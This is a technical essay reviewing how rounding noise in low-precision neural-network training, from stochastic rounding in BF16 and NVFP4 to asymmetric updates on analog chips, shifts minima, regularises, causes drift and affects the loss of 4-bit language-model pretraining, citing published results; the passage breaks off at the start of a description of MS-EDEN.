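The minimum moves because the loss is steeper on the right than on the left. At w = 0, an error of +0.2 produces a slope of 0.221 and an error of −0.2 produces a slope of −0.181. The average slope is 0.020, so gradient descent moves the weight to the left until the average slope is zero. For other losses with small noise, the minimum moves by about −σ²f‴/(2f″), where f″ is the curvature and f‴ is the rate at which it changes. If the curvature is the same everywhere, as in a quadratic loss, the minimum does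 not move.

This shift is hard to see in the loss. Without noise, f(−0.02) is 1.0002, compared with 1 at the true minimum. For small σ, the displacement of the weight grows with σ², but the resulting increase in noise-free loss grows with σ⁴.

### Why the number of bits matters so much

The effect grows with the square of the error, so it depends strongly on the number format. The standard deviation of a BF16 rounding error is at most 2^-8 (about 0.4%) of the number itself. For normally distributed numbers, stochastic rounding to NVFP4 produces a root-mean-square error of about 14% of their typical size. The squared error is about 1,300 times as large in NVFP4 as in BF16, so a curvature effect far too small to detect in BF16 could matter in NVFP4. But the half-trace formula is only a rough guide when errors are as large as 14%, because the terms it leaves out may not be small.

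### Noise in a temporary copy and noise in the stored weights

If a training run keeps master weights w, each step computes the gradient at the rounded copy w + ε, applies it to w and discards ε. If the noise has the same distribution for all values of w, the average of these gradients is the gradient of the loss averaged over ε. To second order, training then descends L + ½ tr(HS), where H is the Hessian of L and S is the covariance of ε.

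The extra term can move the weights only through its slope. *LOTION* (2025) shows that, for quadratic losses, stochastic rounding of the weights raises the average loss by exactly ½ Σ Hᵢᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ₋)(wᵢ₊ − wᵢ), where wᵢ₋ and wᵢ₊ are the representable neighbours of wᵢ. This term is zero at representable values and positive between them, so minimising it would pull the weights towards representable values. But the gradient at the rounded weights still averages to the gradient of the original loss at the unrounded weights, so training that only rounds a copy of the weights at every step does not pull them this way. A penalty in the average loss therefore does not prove that training minimises it, at least when the size of the noise depends on the weight.

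Without master weights, the errors stay in the weights:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) + εₜ.

The gradient is now exact for the stored weight, but errors pile up until later steps correct them. Near a minimum with curvature a, errors of variance σ² per step spread the weight with variance

V = σ²/(ηa(2 − ηa)).

With a = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, V is about 50σ². Once the spread has settled, the average weight stops changing, so the average gradient must be zero. For the loss e^w − w, this means E[e^w] = 1, which puts the average weight at about −V/2, or −25σ². Noise of the same size in a temporary copy of the weight would shift the average weight by only −σ²/2.

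However, the variance of stochastic rounding errors depends on the size of the update. If a stored weight receives an update of size η|g|, where g is its gradient, and the spacing Δ is much larger than the update, the variance of the error is about Δη|g|. Putting this into the formula gives V ≈ Δ|g|/(2a), where |g| is the typical size of the gradient on one batch. The learning rate η cancels, so lowering it doesn't reduce the shift caused by stochastic rounding of the stored weights. It does reduce the shift caused by ordinary gradient noise, which Dieuleveut and colleagues proved to be proportional to the step size.

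### The implicit loss of stochastic rounding

Ozkara, Yu and Park (2025), in *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training*, set out to find the loss that gradient descent minimises in effect when the computer stochastically rounds every weight update. For a loss F and a learning rate η they derive

F_SR(w) = F(w) + (η/4)‖∇F(w)‖² + (η/4)E‖ξ‖².

The second term is also present in exact gradient descent, as Barrett and Dherin showed in 2020. It arises because gradient descent takes finite steps instead of following the slope continuously, and it steers training towards regions where the gradient is small. The third term comes from rounding. The vector ξ is the rounding error in the update, divided by η to give it the units of a gradient.

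For a single weight that is already a representable number, the third term is easy to work out. If the update η|g| is smaller than the spacing Δ, the variance of the rounding error is η|g|(Δ − η|g|). Dividing by η² and multiplying by η/4 gives

¼Δ|g| − (η/4)g².

The second part cancels the finite-step term exactly, which leaves

F_SR(w) = F(w) + ¼ Σ Δᵢ|gᵢ|.

Ozkara and colleagues reach the same penalty in the limit of a small learning rate. For a BF16 weight just above 1, where neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart, the penalty is about 0.002 times the size of the gradient. It shrinks with finer spacing but not with a lower learning rate.

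They warn that when representable numbers are coarsely spaced, the penalty may dominate the loss and training may stagnate. In one of their examples, a weight has to move from 0 to 1, the next representable number. It receives two updates of ½ and then only tiny ones. In exact arithmetic it reaches 1 after two steps. With stochastic rounding it reaches 1 by then with probability ¾. Otherwise it stays at 0 until one of the tiny updates rounds up, which can take arbitrarily long. They also simulated Adam on a simple linear loss with a decaying learning rate. FP32 needed 4,600 steps to reach the target, and BF16 with stochastic rounding needed 7,700 on average. When they raised the minimum learning rate fivefold, stochastic rounding also needed about 4,600 steps.

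The implicit loss needs careful interpretation because its small-step penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so the penalty can't move the minimum of F. It could only affect the path training takes and which of several minima training reaches.

The formula also gives the wrong average path in a simple case. Let F(w) = ½w², let the representable numbers be the integers, and start at w = 1 with η = 0.1. Stochastic rounding leaves the weight at 1 with probability 0.9 and moves it to 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, exactly as in gradient descent without rounding. Following the slope of the implicit loss ½w² + ¼|w| instead gives 0.88 and 0.77, and the disagreement persists as the learning rate shrinks. The likely cause is a step in the proof that swaps averaging and differentiation, as if the rounding error changed smoothly with the weight, although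 a rounded value jumps. The implicit loss is therefore better treated as a heuristic than as an exact description of what training minimises.

The contrast with round-to-nearest depends only on stochastic rounding being unbiased and round-to-nearest being biased, not on that step. For Adam, Ozkara and colleagues prove upper bounds on the average squared gradient. The rounding term is twice as large in the bound for round-to-nearest as in the bound for stochastic rounding. The round-to-nearest bound also has an extra term that grows roughly like Δ/η, so it increases as the learning rate η falls.

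### What happened in the language models

Ozkara and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights on 20 to 49 billion tokens. They compared stochastic rounding with all tensors in BF16, standard mixed precision with FP32 weights, and plain BF16 with round-to-nearest. The table gives perplexity (e raised to the average loss per token) on held-out text, so lower is better. Learning rates are in units of 10^-4.

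| Weights | Stochastic rounding | Mixed precision | BF16, round-to-nearest | Learning rate, stochastic | Learning rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 | 7 | 3 |
| 770M | 12.63 | 12.83 | 15.28 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.3B | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 | 4 | 4 |
| 2.7B | 10.22 | 10.31 | 11.67 | 5 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Stochastic rounding was slightly better than mixed precision at every size and much better than round-to-nearest. But Ozkara and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Stochastic rounding and mixed precision ended up with the same learning rate only for the 1.3-billion-weight model, where the gap between them almost vanished. For three of the five sizes, mixed precision failed to converge at the higher learning rate used for stochastic rounding. Earlier studies that used the same settings for both methods found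 stochastic rounding worse than mixed precision, by 7% in perplexity for a BERT model and by 2% in loss for a model with 420 million weights.

The advantage over mixed precision therefore seems to come mainly from the higher learning rate. Ozkara and colleagues suggest that rounding noise makes successive gradients less correlated, which lets Adam take larger steps without diverging. If so, the noise does change the outcome, but through the stability of training and not necessarily through a penalty on the gradient. (The noise must also be the same on every GPU that holds a copy of the weights. With independent random numbers the copies drift apart, and at high learning rates training can diverge.)

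### Small singular values

Another argument that stochastic rounding acts as a regulariser concerns a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. If the smallest singular value is zero, the matrix maps some direction to zero, and at least one of its columns is redundant.

*Stochastic Rounding Implicitly Regularizes Tall-and-Thin Matrices* (Dexter, Boutsikas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with an n × 2 matrix whose entries are all ½. Suppose the only representable numbers are 0 and 1. Deterministically rounding ½ up produces two identical columns of ones, so the smallest singular value stays at zero. Stochastic rounding sets each entry to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the two columns almost certainly differ. With 10,000 rows, the smallest singular value becomes about 50, and the paper's bound puts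 it above 41 with probability at least 99.7%.

The cause is again the average of a square. If A is the exact matrix and E the matrix of independent zero-mean errors, then

E[(A + E)ᵀ(A + E)] = AᵀA + D,

where D is diagonal and contains the total error variance of each column. The squared singular values of A are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and adding D raises them. In the example, each column contains n errors of variance ¼, so D adds n/4.

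For linear regression this really is a regulariser. If the computer rounds the inputs A and keeps the targets y exact, the average squared error for weights w is

‖Aw − y‖² + wᵀDw,

which is the original loss plus a penalty on large weights. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose and call it ridge regression.

The theorems show that the smallest singular value also rises with high probability in a single rounded matrix. Dexter and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows like the square root of the number of rows and holds no matter how close the original columns are to being redundant. But the matrix has to be extremely tall. With a million rows, their condition allows only about 16 columns, and a factor in one of the correction terms doesn't fall to ½ until there are more than 10^50 rows. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (Ma, Yu and Drineas, 2026) proves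 essentially the same bound when the number of columns is a constant fraction of the number of rows, which is much closer to the shape of real weight matrices. It also shows that if there is a large gap between the big and small singular values, rounding increases the sum of the squares of the small ones.

Ma and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the success of stochastic rounding in low-precision training, since other work has linked the distribution of singular values to how well networks generalise. But both proofs would also work for other independent, bounded, zero-mean noise. In the matrix of halves, the new direction comes entirely from random rounding. The theorems also describe a single rounding of a fixed matrix, without any gradient steps. If a run keeps master weights, the larger singular values belong to a rounded copy that the computer soon discards.

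The size of this effect also depends on the format. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a few columns and entries of about 0.02, each column has a length of about 1.28. If one column is redundant, stochastic rounding to BF16 raises the smallest singular value from zero to only about 0.003. Errors of 14%, as in NVFP4, would raise it to about 0.18. Testing whether this affects training would require tracking the singular values of the master weights in runs that differ only in the rounding rule.

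### Does rounding regularise trained networks?

If rounding acts as a regulariser, it should narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. If it does so through the half-trace term, it should also lead to flatter minima. Most experiments have tested only whether performance on new data improves.

Mellempudi, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Mixed Precision Training With 8-bit Floating Point*, found nearly the opposite with round-to-nearest. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 8-bit weights, activations, error signals and gradients, and 16-bit master weights. The model overfitted, as its training error stayed close to the FP32 run's while its validation error rose. The weights also grew rapidly, despite an explicit L2 penalty on their squares. They blamed noisy gradients early in training. The model did much better when they removed the L2 penalty or replaced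 it with dropout, which randomly switches off units.

When Mellempudi and colleagues used stochastic rounding for activations and gradients and kept the L2 penalty, the overfitting went away. ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 75.70%, compared with 75.47% in FP32. With FP8, ResNet-18 was 0.48 points above its FP32 baseline and ResNet-34 was 0.01 below. These differences are small and reported without run-to-run variation, so they are weak evidence that rounding noise improves on FP32. The experiment is better evidence that stochastic rounding avoids the overfitting that round-to-nearest causes. The researchers inferred regularisation from accuracy and the size of the weights, and didn't measure curvature.

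Much of the other evidence comes from quantisation-aware training, which trains a network with rounded weights and activations so that it can run in low precision. *QReg* (AskariHemmat, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2022) models the rounding errors as Gaussian noise in the weights and, for a squared-error loss, derives a penalty proportional to the noise variance times the squared gradient of the network's predictions. This penalty is the half-trace term with only the part of the Hessian that comes from that gradient.

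They then trained two image classifiers and an object detector (YOLOv5n) at different precisions and tested them on images altered in 19 ways. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model and dataset | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 79.17 | 83.94 | 84.07 | 82.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 49.43 | 51.76 | 53.05 | 50.40 |
| YOLOv5n, VOC | 14.66 | 24.90 | 30.34 | 28.78 |

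The 8-bit models beat FP32 in all three cases, the 4-bit models in two and the 2-bit models in none. AskariHemmat and colleagues take this to confirm that rounding regularises and that the strength depends on the precision. The pattern fits their theory only if 8 bits provide about the right amount of noise and fewer bits provide too much. With evenly spaced levels, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the spacing about 17 times coarser and the penalty almost 300 times stronger, so it would be surprising if the much weaker penalty at 8 bits produced the largest gains. Their methods also clip activations or learn the spacing during training, and either could affect accuracy for other reasons. Like Mellempudi and colleagues, they inferred regularisation from performance.

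Pang and Cai (2025), in *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix*, measured curvature using the trace of the Hessian. They started from LSQ, a standard method of quantisation-aware training that uses round-to-nearest, and added zero-mean noise to the layer inputs. They also used distillation, training the low-precision network to imitate the internal features of a full-precision one. During training on CIFAR-10, the trace was much lower with their method than with LSQ alone for both networks they plotted.

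This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, because the distillation could also have lowered the curvature. The accuracy results do separate the two effects. For ResNet-18 with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, LSQ reached 88.36%. Adding noise raised this to 89.30%, distillation alone to 89.66%, and both together to 89.92%. The best result came from adding noise to each layer only 10% of the time. With noise in every layer at every step, accuracy fell to 89.48%, lower than with distillation alone.

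LSQ already rounds weights and activations at every step, yet it had the high curvature, so the deliberate noise seems to have had an effect that ordinary rounding did not. One possible reason is that LSQ's rounding errors are deterministic and need not average to zero, so the half-trace formula doesn't strictly apply to them.

Pang and Cai also point out that zero-mean noise in one layer generally no longer has mean zero after passing through the next. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If the exact input to such a unit is 0 and rounding turns it into +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average output is 0.05 instead of 0. This systematic shift occurs in the forward pass, before any loss or gradient is calculated.

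A cleaner test would change only the rounding rule. The *pychop* software (Carson and Chen, 2026) supports this kind of comparison. It emulates low-precision formats inside standard neural-network libraries, with deterministic rules and two forms of stochastic rounding, one with probabilities proportional to distance and one with equal probabilities. Carson and Chen tested how precision and rounding rule affect performance on image classification and object detection. Repeating such runs with several seeds and recording the trace of the Hessian would show whether unbiased rounding makes the minima flatter.

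## Noise that depends on the weights, and the drift it causes

Large networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so the best solutions usually form connected curves and surfaces on which the loss is the same everywhere. Gradient descent stops when it reaches such a set, at a point that depends on where it started. Noise can then move the weights further along the set, because no gradient opposes movement in that direction. Over many steps, even a weak average drift could move them far.

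### Drift along a curve of solutions

In the previous section, noise of equal size in two weights raised the average loss least at the solution where the weights were equal. The same loss, halved for convenience, shows whether training drifts there. (This is a calculation for illustration, not a published result.) With weights a and b, the loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)².

Its solutions form the curve ab = 1. The gradient is (ab − 1)b with respect to a and (ab − 1)a with respect to b. A small step therefore changes a² and b² by the same amount, −2η(ab − 1)ab, so a² − b² stays constant. Without noise, a run that reaches a = 2 and b = ½ remains there.

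Now suppose the computer calculates the gradient at noisy copies a + ε₁ and b + ε₂. The errors are independent, have mean zero and variance σ², and are new at every step. The average gradient for a becomes

E[((a + ε₁)(b + ε₂) − 1)(b + ε₂)] = (ab − 1)b + σ²a.

The extra term σ²a comes from the average of (b + ε₂)², and the gradient for b gains σ²b in the same way. The noise therefore pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so at a = 2 and b = ½ the pull on a is four times the pull on b. The loss gradient then restores the product mainly by raising b. On average, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 2ησ², apart from much smaller terms. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this difference halves about every 3,500 steps, and the weights end up near a = b = 0.995.

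If the noise is proportional to each weight, as it roughly is in floating point, the drift almost disappears, like the preference in the average loss. Let the copies be a(1 + δ₁) and b(1 + δ₂), where the relative errors have variance ρ². The average gradients are then

b[(ab − 1) + ρ²ab] for a, and a[(ab − 1) + ρ²ab] for b.

The extra terms now point straight across the curve, in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. They lower the product slightly, to 1/(1 + ρ²), but at leading order they don't move the weights along the curve. With the 14% errors of NVFP4, the product would settle at about 0.98, and a and b could remain as unequal as before. A drift towards a = b appears at the next order, but for σ = ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 it is a hundred times slower than with equal noise.

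Where the noise enters also matters. If errors of equal size go into the stored weights instead of a temporary copy, they raise a² and b² by σ² each on average. The noise itself therefore doesn't change the average of a² − b², but it makes the difference change randomly over time.

### Label noise

The best-understood drift of this kind comes from label noise, which is unrelated to rounding. At every step, training adds a random error of fixed size to the correct answers before computing the gradient. In the two-weight example, the target 1 is replaced with 1 + s or 1 − s. The error changes a by ±ηsb and b by ±ηsa. These changes cancel on average, but their squares add η²s²b² to a² and η²s²a² to b². Each step therefore multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²s², and the weights again drift towards a = b.

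Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, prove a general version for networks with a squared-error loss. If the label errors are ±σ and the batch size is B, training with label noise approaches a stationary point of

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B and, for small learning rates, R ≈ ¼ tr H.

On the curve ab = 1, the trace of the Hessian is a² + b², and descending this penalised loss shrinks a² − b² at the rate found above.

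The proof relies on a balance between two effects. Label noise pushes the weights harder in directions where the predictions are more sensitive to them. When the training loss is near zero, the loss also curves more sharply in those directions, so the gradient pulls the weights back harder. The weights therefore fluctuate with about the same variance, λ/2, in every direction that isn't flat. Putting this variance into the half-trace formula gives ¼λ tr H. At larger learning rates the balance changes, and R penalises the most sharply curved directions more than in proportion to their curvature.

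The theorem assumes that the model is smooth and that training starts close to a solution with almost no training loss. It guarantees only that the run comes near such a stationary point at some step, and its bound on the number of steps can grow like 1/ε⁶, where ε is the desired accuracy in the gradient.

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen et al., 2020) compares label noise with Gaussian noise of equal size in every weight. The model predicts v₁²x₁ + … + v_d²x_d from d inputs. In the true rule, r of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0. There are far fewer training examples than inputs, so many other settings of v also fit the data perfectly.

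With at least about r² examples, label noise and a decreasing learning rate recover the true weights to any chosen accuracy with probability at least 0.9, even from a large starting point. Exact gradient descent from the same start finds a solution that spreads over many inputs and predicts new data badly. Gaussian noise in the weights doesn't help either. HaoChen and colleagues prove that when all the true weights are zero and there are at most d/3 examples, the weights have no stable distribution to settle into. (The same is true of the curve ab = 1. The stable distribution would have to be proportional to e^(−cL) for some constant c. Integrating this over b leaves a multiple of 1/|a|, which has an infinite total.)

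The difference arises because label noise changes each weight vᵢ by an amount proportional to vᵢ. If random errors multiply a weight by 1.1 and 0.9 equally often, each pair of errors leaves it at 0.99 of its previous value, so in most runs the weight shrinks towards zero, where the noise disappears. The gradient keeps the weights needed to fit the data from shrinking to zero. HaoChen and colleagues conclude that noise has two biases, one towards flat regions and another, sometimes stronger, towards regions where the noise is small. Gaussian noise of constant size has only the bias towards flat regions.

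They found a similar difference in a real image classifier, VGG19, trained on CIFAR-100. Training with large batches had made it less accurate. Adding label noise recovered about 15 percentage points, matching small-batch training, while Gaussian noise of the best strength recovered only about 2. The theorem requires enormous label noise, on the order of d² times the square of the initial weights, so we can infer little from it about errors as small as those from rounding.

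### Whether rounding noise meets the conditions

Label noise stays the same size even when the model fits the data perfectly. The rounding error in a floating-point gradient, however, is roughly proportional to the gradient, so it vanishes when every example has a gradient of zero. Mini-batch noise, which comes from computing the gradient on a random batch instead of all the data, vanishes at the same points. As Damian and colleagues point out, a run that starts at a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalizes poorly never leaves it under mini-batch noise alone.

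Noise can still have a lasting effect before it vanishes. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a model similar to HaoChen and colleagues', in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. Without noise, starting from small weights leads to a sparse solution, one with few nonzero coefficients. Starting from large weights spreads the solution over many inputs. In a continuous-time model of training, mini-batch noise leads to the solution that exact training would reach from a smaller starting value,

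α_eff = α exp(−2γh ∫L dt).

Here α is the actual starting value, γ the step size and h the average square of the corresponding input. The integral adds up the training loss over the whole run, so it is larger, and the solution sparser, when the loss falls more slowly. In simulations with 40 examples and 100 inputs, of which five mattered, models trained with mini-batch noise predicted new data better than models trained with exact gradient descent.

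Gradient rounding could have a similar effect early in training, but the proof doesn't apply to it. Mini-batch noise moves the weights only in directions given by the training examples, while stochastic rounding makes an independent error in each entry of the gradient. As in Wang and Mahoney's model, those errors also move the weights in directions that the data hardly constrain.

A language model never fits its text perfectly, so neither mini-batch noise nor rounding noise disappears, but mini-batch noise is likely much larger. Rounding a gradient to NVFP4 with an error of 14% adds variance equal to about 2% of the squared gradient. If most of a batch's gradient is already sampling noise, this raises the variance by only about 2%.

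*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) also raises some doubt about how much mini-batch noise itself matters. It analyses networks that consist only of matrix multiplications. Without label noise, each feature ends at the value that exact gradient descent would give it. With label noise, its value keeps fluctuating, with a stable distribution. Mini-batch noise slows the learning of features but doesn't change their order. But the derivation assumes balanced layers (a² = b² from the start in the two-weight example), so it leaves out the drift along the curve.

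Vyas and colleagues, whom Corlouer and colleagues cite, ran more directly relevant experiments. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh examples at every step, and found that switching from high to low noise partway through led to the same solution as low noise throughout. If this holds for large language models, the much smaller noise from gradient rounding is unlikely to leave a lasting drift of this kind.

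Errors from rounding the weights do persist, because they depend on the size of the weights and not on the gradient. In the two-weight example, noise proportional to the weights produces almost no drift, but rounding errors in real formats are only roughly proportional to the weights. In NVFP4, small weights share their spacing with larger neighbours in the same block, so the drift may not cancel as it does in the example. The theorems also assume new random errors at every step, but with round-to-nearest, a slowly changing weight has nearly the same error for many steps.

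Stochastic rounding of stored weights, without master weights, produces noise that is more like label noise in one respect. In HaoChen and colleagues' model, its variance grows roughly with the square of the weight. This is because the variance is about the product of the weight's update and the spacing between representable values near it, and both are roughly proportional to the weight. But the updates shrink as the model fits the data, and the rounding noise shrinks with them.

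### Zero-mean updates on analog chips

Drift from zero-mean noise is clearer in analog in-memory computing, although rounding isn't the cause there. An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a small resistive element. It multiplies matrices by applying voltages to a grid of these elements and summing the resulting currents. To change a weight, the chip sends pulses that raise or lower the conductance. The effect of a pulse depends on its direction and on the weight's existing value.

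Wu, Rasch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing*, analyse a simple model of such a device. It multiplies upward updates by 1 − w/τ and downward updates by 1 + w/τ, where w is the weight and τ the largest weight the device can hold. At w = 0, the symmetric point, both directions work equally well. Now let the intended update be +g or −g with equal probability. The average change is

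½g(1 − w/τ) − ½g(1 + w/τ) = −gw/τ.

With w = 0.5, τ = 1 and g = 0.01, the weight moves up by 0.005 or down by 0.015, so it falls by 0.005 on average. Zero-mean updates therefore move every weight towards the symmetric point on average.

For an intended update Δ, the device changes the weight w by Δ − |Δ|w/τ. This asymmetry alone doesn't change where training ends, because an exact gradient goes to zero near the optimum, and so does |Δ|. With noise, Δ still averages to zero at the optimum, but the average of |Δ| stays positive, so the second term pulls the weight toward zero.

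Digital hardware can have a similar asymmetry. For example, Fitzgibbon and Felix found that stochastic rounding with three random bits causes a drift towards zero. If updates of 1/16 of the spacing between representable numbers are equally likely in both directions, the average pull towards zero is as large as the update itself, which is as strong as the pull on an analog weight at the end of its range. Correct stochastic rounding has no such pull. Round-to-nearest can also favour one direction at powers of two, where the spacing changes.

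### The penalty and its effect on accuracy

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, show for a single weight that the drift is equivalent to a penalty. If Σ is the average absolute size of the gradient noise, training on the simple device minimises in effect

f(w) + Σw²/(2τ).

For example, let f(w) = ½(w − 0.5)², τ = 1 and the gradient noise be ±0.25. The weight settles around 0.4 instead of 0.5, because at 0.4 the average gradient pushes it up as much as the asymmetry pulls it down. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it weakens both effects by the same factor. In 2024, Wu and colleagues simulated training on a least-squares problem and found that repeatedly halving the learning rate reduced the error of digital training but not that of analog training.

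They also prove a limit on the remaining error. If the largest weight stays at a roughly constant fraction m of τ, the average squared gradient can remain as high as 4σ²m²/(1 − m²), where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. A matching example shows that no better general bound is possible. When m = ½, the bound is 1.33σ², however long training runs.

*Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the penalty to many weights and other response curves. Its theorem applies near the symmetric point and requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction. The theorem identifies a point between the true optimum and the symmetric point where the slope of the penalised loss and the average update are both nearly zero, but it doesn't prove that training ends exactly there. In the paper's simulations of image classifiers, weights from analog training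 clustered more tightly around the symmetric point than weights from digital training.

The effect on accuracy can be large. The 2025 study fine-tuned three classifiers in a simulator of analog hardware, using a device more asymmetric than the linear one. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Tiki-Taka is a correction that Gokmen and Haensch introduced in 2020.

| Model and dataset | Digital | Analog | Analog with Tiki-Taka |
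|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.43 | 84.47 | 94.81 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 96.48 | 95.43 | 96.29 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 96.57 | 94.36 | 96.34 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 81.12 | 68.98 | 76.17 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 83.86 | 78.98 | 80.58 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 83.98 | 79.88 | 80.80 |

Plain analog training was worse than digital training in all six cases, by 1 to 12 points. Analog devices also limit the range of the weights, which could account for part of the gap. But Tiki-Taka, which uses the same kind of device, closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10, so the drift is probably the main cause there. More of the gap remained on CIFAR-100.

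The damage depends on the device and on how much of the network is analog. In the 2024 study, Wu and colleagues put only the last layer of each classifier on a simulated analog device. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within about half a percentage point of digital training, and slightly higher for two of the three models. They suggest that analog noise may make the network more robust, but they don't report how much these small differences vary between runs.

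### Correcting the drift

Tiki-Taka uses a second analog array, which starts at zero and collects the noisy gradients. The chip transfers the second array's contents to the main array in small steps. The second array should hold zero at the optimum, which is also its symmetric point, so the drift pulls it toward the right value. Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that this removes the lasting error on the simple linear device if the noise is large enough to keep the second array near zero.

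Tiki-Taka depends on the symmetric point being at zero. In a 2025 simulation by Wu and colleagues, shifting it by 10 to 30% of the device's range made Tiki-Taka much worse, and eventually worse than plain analog training. The usual remedy is to measure the symmetric point and subtract it using a reference array. *Residual Learning*, the algorithm in the 2026 paper, builds this subtraction into the updates and provably reaches the true optimum if the symmetric point is known. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) handles imperfect references by updating them during training.

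Even with an exact correction, the error after a given number of steps can grow with κ, the ratio between the device's strongest and weakest response to a pulse. Wu and colleagues prove that for Residual Learning, this error grows at most like κ⁴, and in some cases at least like κ². The correction also does not always improve accuracy. On a device with an exponential response curve, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 81.40% to 79.75%, a drop much larger than the spread between runs.

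## FP4 pretraining: a small loss gap and slower learning of rare facts

Developers judge low-precision pretraining mainly by the loss. Language models trained with 4-bit multiplications finish with a loss only about 1 to 2% higher than models trained with 8 or 16 bits. In experiments with small models, however, 4-bit training also increased by roughly 30 to 50% the number of times a model had to see a fact before it could recall it. Part of this increase comes from gradient errors that average to zero.

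### The loss gap in large runs

According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the loss gap between NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model and its FP8 counterpart stayed below 1% for the first 80% of training. It widened only when the learning rate began to fall, and ended slightly above 1.5%. The 4-bit model had higher average benchmark scores in mathematics (86.88% against 86.20%) and multilingual tasks (80.24% against 77.93%), but a lower one in common-sense reasoning (76.75% against 77.29%).

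Because the baseline was FP8, this comparison doesn't show how much worse FP8 itself is than 16-bit training. That difference seems to be small. In *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two existing models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on another 160 billion tokens in FP8. They report loss curves nearly identical to those of BF16, but give no figure for the remaining gap, and the models had already learned much of what they knew before the FP8 training began. In separate fine-tuning runs, FP8 and BF16 scores on reasoning benchmarks typically differed by 1 or 2 points.

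*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several NVFP4 recipes with BF16, using the same software and up to a trillion tokens. With the best recipe, the final loss was just under 1.2% above BF16 for a model with 8 billion weights, and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-weight model that uses only about 3 billion weights for each token. Three runs of NVIDIA's recipe on each model differed in final training loss by at most 0.06%. The gaps to BF16 are more than ten times as large, so 4-bit training very likely causes a small but systematic increase in loss.

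*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports gaps of similar size on chips with built-in 4-bit arithmetic. The table shows the validation loss gap for NVIDIA's model and the training loss gap for the others.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Format | Baseline | Final loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 12B | 10T | NVFP4 | FP8 | slightly above 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B | 1T | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
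| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B | 1T | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Hu | 8B | 160B | NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | BF16 | 0.87% |
| Hu | 8B | 160B | MXFP4 | BF16 | 2.11% |

Short runs are a poor guide to these gaps. In the comparison by Agrusa and colleagues, weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Their 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits, so they kept the last 15% of the network in BF16 for their full runs. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) reports stable training of a model of the same size without keeping any linear layers in BF16, using block scales with a wider range. But that run stopped at 188.7 billion tokens, well before the point where the other model diverged.

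### Different rounding for gradients and forward values

*Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) explains why 4-bit recipes such as NVIDIA's use stochastic rounding for gradients but not for weights and activations. The forward pass should represent numbers with as little squared error as possible. In the backward pass, it matters more that the errors average to zero, because a consistent error pushes the weights in a wrong direction at every step, while zero-mean errors largely cancel over many steps.

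Stochastic rounding is unbiased, but with so few bits it produces a much larger error than round-to-nearest. For normally distributed numbers with variance 1, Panferov and colleagues report a mean squared error in NVFP4 of 0.0235 for stochastic rounding and 0.0090 for round-to-nearest. In the forward pass, the benefit of unbiased rounding would soon be lost, because nonlinear functions turn zero-mean errors into a bias. The backward pass is linear in the gradient once the activations are fixed, so a zero-mean error in the gradient at one layer produces a zero-mean error in the weight gradients.

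The evidence broadly supports this division. NVIDIA continued training its 12-billion-weight model without stochastic rounding from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens, which made the loss worse. Agrusa and colleagues found no clear benefit from also removing the bias from the weights and activations that enter the backward multiplications. In their most stable setting, with the last layers in BF16, all the backward methods they tried gave indistinguishable curves.

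There are also less noisy ways to get unbiased gradients. *Quartet II* introduces a method called MS-EDEN, which works in three steps:

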